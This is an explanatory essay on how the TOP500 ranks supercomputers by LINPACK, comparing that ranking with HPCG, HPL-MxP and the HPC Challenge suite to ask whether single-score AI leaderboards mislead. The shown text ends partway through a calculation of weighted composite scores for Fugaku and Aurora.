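# Single benchmark scores and multi-test suites: what the TOP500 LINPACK dispute suggests for ranking frontier AI models

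## What a benchmark ranking reports, and how LINPACK produces one

A benchmark is a fixed task, or set of tasks, with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. LINPACK, one of the oldest still in use, times how long a computer takes to solve a large system of linear equations. The TOP500, a list of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, has ranked machines by their LINPACK results since 1993. Critics object that this ranking is a poor guide to how well the machines do scientific work, and researchers have built a wider set of tests to show what LINPACK misses. Public tables now rank frontier AI models, the most capable available, by their test scores, and the supercomputer dispute could be read as a warning about those tables.

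### Scores, suites and profiles

The *headline score* of a ranking is the one figure by which people know and report it. For the TOP500, that figure is currently 2.198 exaflop/s, the LINPACK result of LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, China. (One exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second, and a floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts.) Headline scores are easily repeated, and people attach further meanings to them as they do so. The Express Tribune (2026) reported LineShine's result as China overtaking the United States. It also included a caution from experts that the result might reveal more about Beijing's wish to look self-sufficient in computing than about its place in the AI race.

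A *suite* is a group of benchmarks that testers run together, each measuring something different. The HPC Challenge suite, or HPCC, has seven, including LINPACK and a test of how fast data moves to and from memory. A *profile* lists the results of a suite side by side without combining them. TOP500's entry for LineShine is close to a small profile. It lists 2,198 petaflop/s (thousandths of an exaflop/s) on LINPACK, 22 petaflop/s on a memory-heavy test called HPCG, and a power draw of 42 megawatts. A *composite index* combines the results into one number. Suppose an AI model correctly answers 80% of a set of mathematics questions and 60% of a set of programming questions. Its index is 70 if the two sets count equally, and 75 if mathematics counts three times as much.

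*Rank correlation* is a number from -1 to 1 that tells how closely two tests agree on the order of the same systems. In Spearman's version, one takes the difference d between each system's two ranks, and for m systems calculates

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orders and -1 for opposite orders. The top six machines in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranking for June are, in LINPACK order, LineShine, El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora, HPC7 and Fugaku. On HPCG, Fugaku rises from sixth to third, Frontier falls from third to fourth and Aurora falls from fourth to sixth. The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/210 = 0.6. Six machines from the top of one list are far too few to judge either test.

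### From a user's guide to the TOP500

LINPACK was originally a library of Fortran routines for linear algebra, and the benchmark grew out of its manual. *The LINPACK Benchmark* (Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet, 2002) calls it "in some sense, an accident". The 1979 user's guide had an appendix of timings for one problem, 100 equations in 100 unknowns, on 23 computers. Users could look up their machine and extrapolate to the size of their own problem. Jack Dongarra, the computer scientist who introduced the benchmark, went on collecting results "more as a hobby than anything else", and by 2002 the collection covered more than 1,300 systems. The benchmark later gained a version with 1,000 equations, and then one with no fixed size for parallel machines that would finish the smaller problems too quickly to reach their full performance.

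The ranking had a separate origin. From 1986 Hans Meuer, of the University of Mannheim, published yearly counts of each manufacturer's installed vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. By the early 1990s these counts were no longer very useful. Machines with large numbers of parallel processors were spreading, the best workstations were gaining on supercomputers, and the gap between the cheapest and the fastest systems was enormous. According to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*, the solution was to replace the fixed definition of "supercomputer" with a measure that could change with the technology. Meuer and his colleague Erich Strohmaier compiled a list of the 500 most powerful systems, whatever their design. *TOP500 Supercomputer Sites* (Dongarra, Meuer and Strohmaier, 1993), the report on the first edition, ranked each machine by its best LINPACK performance.

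They presented that first list in Mannheim in June 1993. The top system was a CM-5 from Thinking Machines Corporation, installed at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its 1,024 processors reached 59.7 gigaflop/s (billions of operations per second). LineShine's score is about 37 million times higher.

TOP500 chose LINPACK because it was widely used and results existed for almost all relevant systems, according to *The Linpack Benchmark* on its site. This reasoning rests on availability and leaves open whether solving dense systems of linear equations resembles the machines' usual work. *The Linpack Benchmark* also acknowledges that LINPACK performance does not reflect a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can".

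### What HPL does

The TOP500 uses a version of the test called High Performance LINPACK, or HPL. The program builds a problem, times how long the computer takes to solve it, checks the answer and converts the time into a score.

HPL solves the equation Ax = b for x, where A is an n-by-n table of numbers, b is a list of n numbers, and x is a list of n unknowns. It fills A and b with random numbers, which makes the system *dense*. This means that practically every unknown appears in every equation, and there are no blocks of zeros to skip.

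The operator picks n, and a larger n usually gives a better score. The arithmetic grows with n³ while the data grow only with n², so in a larger problem the processors do more work on each number they fetch. Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500* (2007) recommends choosing the largest problem that fits, which usually means filling about 80% of memory. LineShine used n = 37,647,359 for its winning run. At eight bytes per number, the table alone takes up 11.3 petabytes. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) puts the whole machine's memory at roughly 13 petabytes.

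To solve the equations, HPL uses *LU factorisation with partial pivoting*, which is the schoolbook method of eliminating unknowns one at a time, in an organised form. Two equations are enough to show it:

x₁ + 2x₂ = 5
4x₁ + 2x₂ = 8

The program pivots first: it finds the equation with the largest coefficient of x₁, here the second, and moves it to the top, since dividing by small numbers would magnify rounding errors. It then subtracts a quarter of that equation from the other, which removes x₁ and leaves 1.5x₂ = 3. So x₂ = 2, and substituting this into the top equation gives x₁ = 1. With n equations, the program repeats the elimination for each unknown until it has split A (with its rows reordered) into a lower triangular table L, which holds the multipliers such as the quarter, and an upper triangular table U, which holds the simplified equations. The last row of U has one unknown, the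 row above it two, and so on, so the program can solve for the unknowns from the bottom up.

When the clock has stopped, HPL generates A and b afresh and measures how far Ax falls from b. Dongarra and colleagues give the check as

‖Ax − b‖ / (‖A‖ · ‖x‖ · n · ε),

where the double bars stand for the size of a table or list of numbers and ε is the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, about 10⁻¹⁶. As Netlib's *HPL Algorithm* explains, the answer passes if the error measure stays below a threshold of the order of 1. In other words, the solution may be wrong by about as much as honest rounding would make it, and no more.

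The score is then

(2/3 n³ + 2n²) / time.

The numerator is the number of operations the standard method needs. Clearing one unknown means updating every number in the remaining block with one multiplication and one addition. If that block is m by m, this takes m² of each, and summing over the blocks from m = n − 1 down to 1 gives about n³/3 multiplications and n³/3 additions. For the original problem, with n = 100, the sum 1² + 2² + … + 99² is 328,350, the number of additions Dongarra and colleagues list. The 2n² term covers the final solving steps and hardly matters when n is large.

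As an illustration, take n = 30 million. The formula gives about 1.8 × 10²² operations, and a machine running at 2.198 exaflop/s finishes them in about 8,200 seconds, or 2.3 hours. LineShine's real problem was larger: 3.6 × 10²² operations, which at the same rate works out at four and a half hours. (The illustration also flatters the machine somewhat. TOP500's entry gives 29,880,729 as the size at which LineShine reaches only half its top rate. That looks high for a half-speed size, but if it is right, a real run at 30 million would take nearly twice as long.)

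The formula uses the same operation count whatever method the machine uses. The TOP500 therefore forbids Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations, because a machine using it would be credited with arithmetic it never did. The rules also forbid imitating 64-bit arithmetic with integers, and working in lower precision and then refining the answer. A separate test called HPL-MxP allows the lower-precision method.

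Within those limits operators may tune as much as they like, and they do. HPL lets them choose how to divide the table, how to spread the pieces over the processors, and which of six schemes to use for passing results along. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes this tuning on Aurora, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Early in the run, matrix multiplication took most of the time. Later, as the remaining block shrank, swapping rows between processors took up most of the time and the speed fell. The team arranged the processors to delay that change as long as possible, and reserved particular network cards for particular phases of the calculation. Aurora went from 0.585 exaflop/s in November 2023 to 1.012 in May 2024, mostly because the later run used 9,234 nodes (the machine's separate computing units) instead of 5,439. Its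 operators have made no full-system submission since November 2024 because they gave the time to science instead. The TOP500 therefore ranks each machine by its best performance in a specially prepared run, which may be years old.

### Who leads now

LineShine entered the list in first place in June 2026. It was still first when TOP500 (2026) announced the next edition on 16 November, and the rest of the top ten was also unchanged. The table shows the top five, with figures from TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) list. *Rmax* is the HPL score. *Rpeak* is the theoretical peak, the rate the hardware would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every cycle.

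| Rank | Machine | Location | Rmax (exaflop/s) | Rpeak (exaflop/s) | Rmax as share of Rpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | Shenzhen, China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% |
| 2 | El Capitan | Livermore, United States | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% |
| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge, United States | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne, United States | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% |

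El Capitan would rank first by theoretical peak. But manufacturers can calculate a peak on paper, whereas an HPL score requires a machine to run for hours without failing and get a correct answer. This is the strongest argument for HPL on its own terms. The list also still serves its original purpose of providing statistics. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports 163 American systems and 18 Chinese ones in the November edition, although a Chinese system ranks first.

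### The argument from LINPACK to AI

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score. The case for distrusting leaderboards based on the TOP500's history is an argument from analogy with four numbered premises, the fourth of which is meant to follow from the other three.

1. LINPACK's order misleads about useful performance.
2. A suite of tests told more than LINPACK did, but lost the publicity because it had no total.
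3. AI leaderboards resemble LINPACK in the respects that matter.
4. So AI leaderboards mislead too.

The first premise is about the order of the machines, not the size of their scores. If every supercomputer ran real scientific programs at a hundredth of its HPL speed, the scores would greatly overstate performance on those programs, but the ranking would still be accurate. The ranking would be misleading if machines changed places when the work changed, and rank correlation measures how much the order changes.

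The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which does not specify the similarities that matter. Several could matter. Both kinds of ranking have a headline score, both use tasks that stand in for a much wider range of work, and in both the builders know what the test rewards and can prepare for it. Similar publicity alone would not be enough, since a famous score can also be accurate.

The second premise is that the suite lost attention because it had no total score, and not because, for example, it was harder to run or arrived ten years after the list. AI leaderboards could mislead even if this premise were false, but it matters for the remedy. Anyone who hopes to replace a single AI score with a profile of several scores needs to know why the earlier attempt failed to catch on.

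## What LINPACK leaves out and how far it misorders supercomputers

TOP500 publishes enough figures to test the premise that LINPACK's order misleads about useful performance. A ranking could mislead by putting machines in the wrong order. It could also get the order right but misrepresent the gaps between machines, so that one with four times the score does only slightly more work. Or it could be accurate on both counts and still do harm, because people buy worse machines to climb it. The premise is about order, but gaps matter to anyone choosing between two machines, and incentives matter to anyone designing a better ranking.

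### Arithmetic per number fetched

A processor can do arithmetic far faster than memory can deliver numbers to it. This slows a program more when it performs fewer operations on each number it fetches.

HPL performs about ⅔n arithmetic operations for each number in its n-by-n table, which came to 25 million in LineShine's winning run. No chip can hold the whole table close to its arithmetic units, so HPL works through it in blocks. Multiplying two blocks of 500 by 500 numbers takes 250 million operations, since each of the 250,000 results needs 500 multiplications and 500 additions. The two blocks contain half a million numbers, so the chip does 500 operations for each number it fetches. Together with the block of results, they occupy 6 megabytes and fit easily in the cache (small, very fast memory on the chip) of LineShine's LX2 processor, which has 28.5 megabytes for every 38 cores (Cozma,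 2026, *TOP500 at ISC’26*).

Many problems in physics and engineering instead produce *sparse* systems of equations, in which most coefficients are zero. To calculate how heat spreads through a piece of metal, for example, a program divides the metal into small cells and writes one equation for each. A cell's temperature depends directly only on the cells that touch it. In three dimensions there are 26 of these, so each equation has 27 nonzero coefficients, including one for the cell itself. With a million cells, the full table of coefficients would have a trillion entries, but programs store only the nonzero ones, which number about 27 million.

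HPCG, or High Performance Conjugate Gradients, times a machine solving a sparse system of linear equations, Ax = b. The conjugate gradient method starts from a guess at x, measures how far Ax is from b, moves the guess in a direction that reduces the error, and repeats. On each pass through the stored coefficients, the program uses each one for one multiplication and one addition. The coefficients don't all fit in cache, so the program has to fetch them from memory again for the next pass. Processors working on neighboring parts of the problem also have to exchange values along their shared edges, and all the processors have to add up totals across the machine before they can continue. The score therefore depends mostly on the speed of the memory and the network.

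Cozma puts the LX2's peak at 60.3 teraflop/s (trillions of operations per second). To run at that rate, the chip needs about 1 terabyte per second from memory if it performs 500 operations on each eight-byte number. If it performs only two, it needs about 240 terabytes per second, far more than main memory can deliver. On HPCG, LineShine's 45,360 processors averaged just under 0.5 teraflop/s each, or 0.8% of their peak, compared with 80% on HPL.

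A low percentage does not by itself mean that machines are ranked in the wrong order, but designers balance arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth differently. The A64FX processor in Fugaku, a Japanese machine, has a peak of only 3.4 teraflop/s and memory that delivers about 1 terabyte per second. The LX2 would need about 18 terabytes per second to match that ratio.

### How far the order changes

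The table shows the ten machines with the highest HPCG results in TOP500's June 2026 ranking. The last column gives the HPCG result as a percentage of the HPL result.

| HPCG rank | Machine | TOP500 rank (HPL) | HPL (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | 1 | 2,198.4 | 22.00 | 1.00% |
| 2 | El Capitan | 2 | 1,809.0 | 17.41 | 0.96% |
| 3 | Fugaku | 9 | 442.0 | 16.00 | 3.62% |
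| 4 | Frontier | 3 | 1,353.0 | 14.05 | 1.04% |
| 5 | HPC7 | 6 | 571.5 | 5.95 | 1.04% |
| 6 | Aurora | 4 | 1,012.0 | 5.61 | 0.55% |
| 7 | LUMI | 11 | 379.7 | 4.59 | 1.21% |
| 8 | CHIE-4 | 21 | 135.4 | 3.76 | 2.78% |
| 9 | Alps | 10 | 434.9 | 3.67 | 0.84% |
| 10 | Leonardo | 12 | 241.2 | 3.11 | 1.29% |

The top two machines are the same on both tests. Below them, Fugaku and CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine in Japan, climb the most. CHIE-4 goes from 21st on HPL to eighth on HPCG. Renumbering the ten machines from 1 to 10 in HPL order makes Fugaku sixth and CHIE-4 tenth. The squared differences between the two rankings then add up to 24, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 144/990 = 0.85. Of the 45 possible pairs of machines, 38 keep their order. Some of the seven that switch are far apart on HPL. Frontier is three times as fast as Fugaku on that test, and Alps is three times as fast as CHIE-4, but on HPCG Fugaku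 is faster than Frontier and CHIE-4 is faster than Alps.

Much of the 0.85 correlation comes from differences in machine size. The largest HPL score in the table is 16 times the smallest, and a machine with many times more hardware will usually score higher on any test. For the top six machines alone, ρ was 0.6. Adding the other four raises it to 0.85 because they are smaller and take the last four places in both rankings.

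Dividing each score by the machine's power draw removes some of the effect of size. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives power figures for seven of the ten. Among these seven, ρ is 0.75 for the raw scores and 0.5 for the scores per watt. Alps is second on HPL per watt and sixth on HPCG per watt, while Fugaku is last on the first measure and fourth on the second. The estimate is imprecise with only seven machines, and the power figures are for HPL runs, but the two rankings agree less once the effect of size is reduced.

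The choice of machines also affects the result. TOP500 filled the table by HPCG score, which excludes machines with a high HPL score and a poor HPCG score and so makes the tests seem to agree more. (A table of all 500 machines would probably still show a higher ρ, because their sizes vary even more.) JUPITER Booster, Microsoft's Eagle and the Italian energy company Eni's HPC6 are in the HPL top ten but missing from the table. JUPITER's operators have submitted no HPCG result. HPC6 probably has none either, since it shares its design with Frontier and LUMI. If its HPCG score were a similar percentage of its HPL score to theirs, it would reach 5 to 6 petaflop/s, enough for a place in the table. An operator who expects a poor result has little reason to submit one. According to HPCG (2025), the benchmark's own site, a few submitted results may be absent from the TOP500 for other reasons, such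 as a missed deadline.

Aurora's HPCG run used 39% of the machine, according to Intel's May 2024 announcement, whereas its HPL run used 87%. If HPCG performance had grown in proportion to the share of the machine used, a run on 87% would have reached about 12.5 petaflop/s and placed fifth. Aurora's HPCG score would then be 1.2% of its HPL score, which is ordinary, and ρ for the ten machines would be 0.87.

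The November 2026 edition changed little. *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (Открытые системы, 2026) gives the same top three on HPCG. The main addition is Hangang, a South Korean machine that entered 12th on HPL with 342.6 petaflop/s and eighth on HPCG with 4.29 (翁, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, 2026). If the other results are unchanged since June, Hangang displaces Leonardo from the table and ρ is 0.84.

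Hangang and Alps use the same Nvidia GH200 chips in the same model of HPE hardware, but their order reverses between the two benchmarks. Alps is 27% faster on HPL, and Hangang is 17% faster on HPCG. The network may be part of the reason. *슈퍼컴 6호기 한강 실측성능 전세계 12위 올라* (박, 2026) reports that Hangang's network gives each graphics processor twice the bandwidth available in El Capitan and Frontier, and Alps has the same generation of network as those two. Differences in tuning could also explain some of the gap.

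On this evidence, HPL distinguishes much larger machines from smaller ones fairly well, but it poorly predicts which of two machines of similar size will solve a sparse problem faster.

### How far the distances change

HPL is a worse guide to the size of the performance gaps between machines than to their order. HPCG results range from 0.55% of HPL results for Aurora to 3.62% for Fugaku. Without Aurora, the lowest share is 0.84%, so even then the ratio between two machines' HPL scores can differ from the ratio between their HPCG scores by a factor of four.

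El Capitan and Fugaku draw almost the same power, 29.7 and 29.9 megawatts. El Capitan is 4.1 times as fast on HPL but only 9% faster on HPCG. A research group that had seen only the HPL scores would expect its programs to finish on El Capitan in about a quarter of the time they take on Fugaku. If those programs behave like HPCG, they would finish only about a twelfth sooner.

The same distortion affects judgements of progress. Fugaku set its HPL and HPCG scores in 2020, and by the end of 2025 El Capitan held both records. Over those five years the HPL record quadrupled, while the HPCG record rose by 9%. In November 2025, TOP500 still ranked Fugaku second on HPCG, although it had fallen to seventh on HPL.

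The gap between two machines does not always change this much. LineShine leads El Capitan by 22% on HPL and by 26% on HPCG, so HPL gives about the right impression of the gap between the top two machines on the list. But readers cannot tell from HPL scores alone which gaps will be similar on other tests.

### Lower precision changes the order again

HPCG has the same 64-bit arithmetic as HPL but uses memory differently. HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision test, solves a dense system of equations, as HPL does, but the machine factorises the matrix with shorter numbers, such as 16 or 8 bits, which many chips handle much faster, and then corrects the answer.

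Solving 3x = 1 shows how the correction works. Suppose low-precision arithmetic gives 0.33 as the inverse of 3. The first answer is then x = 0.33, and 3 × 0.33 falls short of 1 by 0.01. Multiplying this shortfall by the same rough inverse gives a correction of 0.0033, which improves the answer to 0.3333. Another round gives 0.333333. Finding the rough inverse takes the most computation, but it happens only once and in low precision. Only measuring the shortfall, which takes little computation, needs full precision.

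In June El Capitan led this test with 16.7 exaflop/s, followed by Aurora with 11.6 and Frontier with 11.4. Открытые системы lists the same top three for November. LineShine was fourth in June with 7.92, barely ahead of JUPITER Booster. LineShine's score was 3.6 times its HPL result, compared with 9.2 times for El Capitan and 24.4 times for CHIE-4. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes this modest gain to LineShine's use of general-purpose processors only, without dedicated low-precision accelerators. Anyone who takes LineShine's first place on HPL as a sign of strength in AI is relying on a test that forbids the low-precision arithmetic used in most AI training.

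Eight machines appear in the June top ten of both HPCG and HPL-MxP. Among these eight, HPL's rank correlation is 0.83 with HPCG and 0.74 with HPL-MxP, but the correlation between HPCG and HPL-MxP is only 0.33 (0.40 with Aurora's HPCG result scaled up as above). Fugaku is third of the eight on HPCG and last on HPL-MxP.

HPL's order is closer to each of the other two than they are to each other. This makes it harder to defend the simplest form of the premise, that HPL hides a true order that a better test would reveal. A more accurate objection is that HPL gives one order when different users need different ones. A buyer who replaced HPL with HPCG would get a better guide to sparse problems but a worse one to low-precision work.

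HPCG and HPL-MxP are also stand-ins for useful work, and many real programs fall between HPL and HPCG in how much arithmetic they do per number. Running a common set of complete scientific programs on every machine would give more direct evidence, but TOP500 publishes no such results.

### Buying a machine for its rank

Incentives are harder to study than order or distance, because nobody can observe which machines computing centres would have bought without the list. William Kramer, who was deputy project director of Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, gave an insider's account in *Top problems with the TOP500* (Kramer, 2012). He announced that Blue Waters would not submit a result "this fall or any other time". The National Science Foundation, which funded the machine, had approved the decision.

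Kramer's central example is a version of Blue Waters that the centre chose not to buy. Kramer estimated that it could have had three to four times the peak speed for the same cost. All its nodes would have had graphics processors, with very little memory and extremely small storage. It would almost certainly have led the TOP500 for quite a while, but many science teams would have found it very hard to program, and it would have severely limited which applications they could run.

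This trade is plausible because memory speed and storage hardly affect an HPL score, so a centre that wants a higher score can spend less on them and more on arithmetic. HPL needs enough memory to hold its table of numbers, but having less does little harm. With a quarter of the memory, n falls by half, and the chip can still do 500 operations on each number it fetches. The run would lose some efficiency, but probably much less than it gained from tripling the peak.

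The column is weaker evidence about what other centres did. Kramer wrote that some had skewed their purchases in this way, but named none of them and gave no costing for the estimate. Kramer also had an interest in defending Blue Waters, which had given up peak speed for other things. That choice is also an example of a centre resisting the temptation. If the estimate is roughly right, the column does show how large the temptation was.

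Kramer also objected that rank tracks funding. He argued that a site's spending affects its position at least as much as programming skill, system design or the general progress of chips. Kramer wanted the list to print each machine's cost beside its score, as reports on an earlier suite, the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, had once done. TOP500's June 2026 table has columns for cores, peak speed and power, but none for cost. If Kramer is right, funding also helps to explain why HPL and HPCG agree as well as they do, because larger budgets buy larger machines, which score higher on both. The Green500, a companion list that ranks the same machines by HPL performance per watt, gives some idea of how much size affects the TOP500 order. Its leader in June, a machine in Toulouse called KAIROS, was 446th on the TOP500.

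Another complaint was that a high rank does not mean scientists can use the machine. Some systems had entered the list while still being assembled at the factory, and Kramer wanted it to include only machines in full service. A milder form of the problem persists. Hangang took 12th place in November 2026, but 박 reports that its official service begins on 14 December. 翁 reports that 22 applications have run on the whole of LineShine and that programmers have adapted more than 220 to it. Those figures are better evidence of usability than its 2.198 exaflop/s, but they do not affect its rank.

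The TOP500 can rank only machines whose owners choose to submit a result, so some are missing from the list. Kramer wrote that many government and industry sites were already staying off it without announcing it. Their absence may matter more now. Only 27 systems were new in November 2026, the fewest in the list's history, and TOP500's organisers see new hardware going into large AI clusters instead. 翁 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that five American cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Much of this hardware is not on the list, although Microsoft's Eagle is.

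Kramer's preferred replacement was a set of tests built from full applications, like those several American agencies already used when buying machines. TOP500 has since added HPCG alongside HPL, but its main ranking still uses HPL alone.

TOP500 itself says that HPL does not reflect overall performance, and an HPL score is an accurate measure of how fast a machine solved a dense system of equations. The list's defenders can therefore answer the charge that it makes a false claim. But a reader who sees only HPL scores cannot tell that Fugaku nearly matches El Capitan on sparse problems. The disclaimer also does not remove the incentive that worried Kramer. A centre that knows HPL does not measure overall performance may still skew its purchase towards HPL to impress politicians and funding agencies that pay attention to the rank.

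## The HPC Challenge suite and why it did not displace LINPACK

Kramer criticised the TOP500 from outside, but some people who worked on the list had been looking for a better measure for years. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called High Productivity Computing Systems, which paid computer makers to design machines for national security work such as code-breaking and weapons analysis. DARPA wanted to judge these machines by real rather than peak performance. A team under Dongarra built the HPC Challenge suite, or HPCC, for the programme and released the first version in 2003.

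Dongarra had also introduced the LINPACK benchmark and co-written the first TOP500 report, so the push for other tests came partly from the people behind the ranking. Hachman reported in *Alternative Supercomputer Metrics Sought* (2004) that Strohmaier, who maintained the list, was working on another test, a memory benchmark called Apex-MAP. He told Hachman that LINPACK "only measures a single spot on the high end of the performance scale".

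The second premise of the argument from LINPACK to AI is that HPCC was more informative than LINPACK and that it got less publicity because it had no total score. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the second.

### Two kinds of locality

The designers sorted programs by how they use memory. A program has high *temporal locality* if it uses the same data again soon after first using it, when the data are probably still in cache. It has high *spatial locality* if it uses data that lie side by side in memory. Memory delivers data to the chip in small blocks, often of 64 bytes, which is enough for eight 64-bit numbers. A program that reads a list from start to finish uses all eight, while a program that jumps around in memory may use only one.

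HPL has high temporal and spatial locality because it reuses the numbers in each block many times and reads whole rows of adjacent numbers. A machine can therefore do well on HPL but poorly on programs that lack one or both kinds of locality. In *Introduction to the HPC Challenge Benchmark Suite*, Luszczek, Dongarra and colleagues (2005) drew the two kinds as the axes of a chart and chose tests near its four corners. Real applications, such as fluid dynamics, radar calculations and signal processing, fall somewhere in the middle, so a machine's speed on them should lie roughly between its results on the corner tests.

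| Test | Task | Part of the machine it stresses | Spatial locality | Temporal locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPL | Solve a dense system of linear equations | Arithmetic units, across the whole machine | High | High |
| DGEMM | Multiply two dense matrices | Arithmetic units of each processor | High | High |
| STREAM | Multiply a long list by a constant and add another list | Memory bandwidth | High | Low |
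| PTRANS | Swap a matrix's rows and columns and add a second matrix | Network capacity for large messages | High | Low |
| FFT | Split a signal into its frequencies | Memory and network together | Low | High |
| RandomAccess | Update random entries in a huge table | Memory and network, with small scattered requests | Low | Low |
| Bandwidth and latency | Pass messages between processors | Network speed and delay | Not on the chart | Not on the chart |

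STREAM calculates a = b + αc, where a, b and c are lists and α is a constant. For each element, the processor reads two numbers and writes one, moving 24 bytes for two arithmetic operations. The lists fill at least a quarter of the memory, so they cannot fit in cache, and the score, in bytes per second, depends almost entirely on the speed of main memory.

RandomAccess is the test least like HPL. It fills up to half the memory with a table, then repeatedly picks an entry at random, combines it with a random number and writes it back. A full run makes four times as many updates as the table has entries. Each update needs eight bytes from an unpredictable place, and when the whole machine shares one table, that place is usually in another processor's memory. The score is in billions of updates per second, or GUPS. Under the rules Dongarra and Luszczek give in *HPC Challenge*, up to 1% of the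 entries may be wrong at the end. Processors can therefore update the table without locking it, even though two of them may occasionally update the same entry at once and lose one of the changes.

The fast Fourier transform, or FFT, repeatedly combines numbers that are far apart in a list. With a billion numbers, each one takes part in about 30 rounds of arithmetic, which accounts for the high temporal locality. PTRANS does hardly any arithmetic, but pairs of processors have to exchange large pieces of the matrix at the same time, which loads the entire network.

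The last test measures latency with 8-byte messages and bandwidth with 2-million-byte messages, each in two ways. In the "ping-pong" version, one pair of processors exchanges messages while the others wait. In the ring version, all processors send at once, each to two partners. In results that Luszczek and colleagues collected in October 2004, processors in a randomly ordered ring achieved between 4% and 45% of the ping-pong bandwidth. A buyer who saw only the ping-pong figure for the worst of these networks would have overestimated its bandwidth under load by a factor of more than 20.

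HPCC also runs some tests on a single processor, on all processors separately, and on all processors working together. Comparing the results helps to locate a bottleneck. For example, if STREAM runs quickly on one processor but slowly when all of them run it at once, the processors are probably competing for the same memory.

Most of these tests were older than HPCC. Luszczek and colleagues acknowledged that the suite might look like "merely a packaging effort", but argued that every machine would now run the same tests under the same conditions, with the results in one place.

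### What the suite added

Dongarra and Luszczek compared the suite with the TOP500 of June 2006. Five machines in that list's top ten had HPCC results.

| Machine | TOP500 rank | HPL (teraflop/s) | PTRANS (gigabytes/s) | STREAM (terabytes/s) | FFT (gigaflop/s) | RandomAccess (GUPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L | 1 | 259.2 | 4,666 | 160 | 2,311 | 35.5 |
| BlueGene W | 2 | 83.9 | 172 | 50 | 1,235 | 21.6 |
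| ASC Purple | 3 | 57.9 | 553 | 44 | 842 | 1.03 |
| Columbia | 4 | 46.8 | 91 | 21 | 230 | 0.25 |
| Red Storm | 9 | 33.0 | 1,813 | 44 | 1,118 | 1.02 |

BlueGene/L led on all five tests. Red Storm was last of the five machines on HPL but second on PTRANS, where it was more than ten times as fast as BlueGene W. The rank correlation with HPL is 0.9 for RandomAccess, 0.7 for FFT and 0.3 for PTRANS. These figures are very rough because they cover only five machines, and Red Storm causes most of the disagreement.

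The gaps between machines change even more than the order. BlueGene W was 1.4 times as fast as ASC Purple on HPL and 21 times as fast on RandomAccess. Dongarra and Luszczek warned that even a small share of random memory accesses can slow an application badly on a machine that handles them poorly. For example, suppose a program makes one random update for every 10,000 arithmetic operations, and each machine does both kinds of work at its measured rate, one after the other. BlueGene W needs 0.12 nanoseconds for the arithmetic and 0.05 for the update, or 0.17 in total. ASC Purple needs 0.17 for the arithmetic and 0.97 for the update, or 1.14 in total. The program therefore takes about seven times as long on ASC Purple, which a buyer could not predict from the HPL scores.

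The suite therefore provided more information than LINPACK, at least about these machines. The calculation also shows how the suite's designers meant it to be used. A buyer would divide an application into phases, each resembling one of the tests, estimate the time for each phase and add them up. This takes knowledge of the application that a newspaper reader doesn't have and that many buyers would have to work to get.

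### Dongarra's keynote

In January 2007, Dongarra spoke at a benchmarking workshop in Austin, Texas, on whether HPCC was a candidate for replacing LINPACK in the TOP500. In *The HPC Challenge Benchmark*, Dongarra (2007) sorted LINPACK's properties into good, bad and ugly.

LINPACK's first good point was "One number". It was also simple to define and easy to rank by, its problem size could grow with the machines, and a run put the system under load for a few hours.

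The first bad point was that LINPACK emphasized peak processor speed and the number of processors. It did not stress memory bandwidth or the network, or test how well a machine collects data from scattered addresses. It also did not reflect Amdahl's law, which states that the part of a program that cannot be divided among processors limits how much faster the program can run. If 1% of the work is indivisible, adding processors can never make the program more than 100 times faster. HPL mostly avoids this limit because operators run larger problems on larger machines, and the divisible part of the work grows faster than the rest. The complaint about the network is too strong for the largest current machines, since Goto and colleagues found that swapping rows between Aurora's processors took up most of the time late in an HPL run. The ugly points were "MachoFlops" and "Benchmarketeering hype".

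An HPCC run, by contrast, produced 188 numbers. The website showed the main ones in tables and on radar charts, with one spoke for each result. It gave no overall ranking, and Dongarra's slides state that this was intentional. Dongarra knew what it would cost: "Of course everyone wants a single number." Many people had suggested weighting the seven tests to get one:

Score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₇s₇

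Here s₁ to s₇ are a machine's results on the seven tests, and each w is the weight given to the corresponding test. Dongarra objected that the weights depend on the user's mix of jobs. A weather service and a quantum chemistry group need different things from a machine, so they should weight the tests differently. Dongarra proposed a separate set of weights for each user or site, with a software tool that would analyse a program and work out the weights from it. The tool would also flag any kind of work that the suite did not test.

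The answer to the question in the title was effectively no. Dongarra expected the TOP500 to continue because of its historical record, its statistics on which machines people install, its impartiality, its simplicity and, as the slide put it, "Its fun".

### How the weights decide the winner

Current results for Fugaku and Aurora show how much depends on the weights, even with only two tests. HPL results are much larger numbers than HPCG results, so the first step is to put them on a common scale. LineShine leads on both tests. As a fraction of its scores in TOP500's June ranking, Fugaku gets 0.20 on HPL and 0.73 on HPCG, and Aurora gets 0.46 and 0.26. If HPL has weight w and HPCG has the rest, the totals are

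Fugaku: 0.20w + 0.73(1 − w)
Aurora: 0.46w + 0.26(1 − w)

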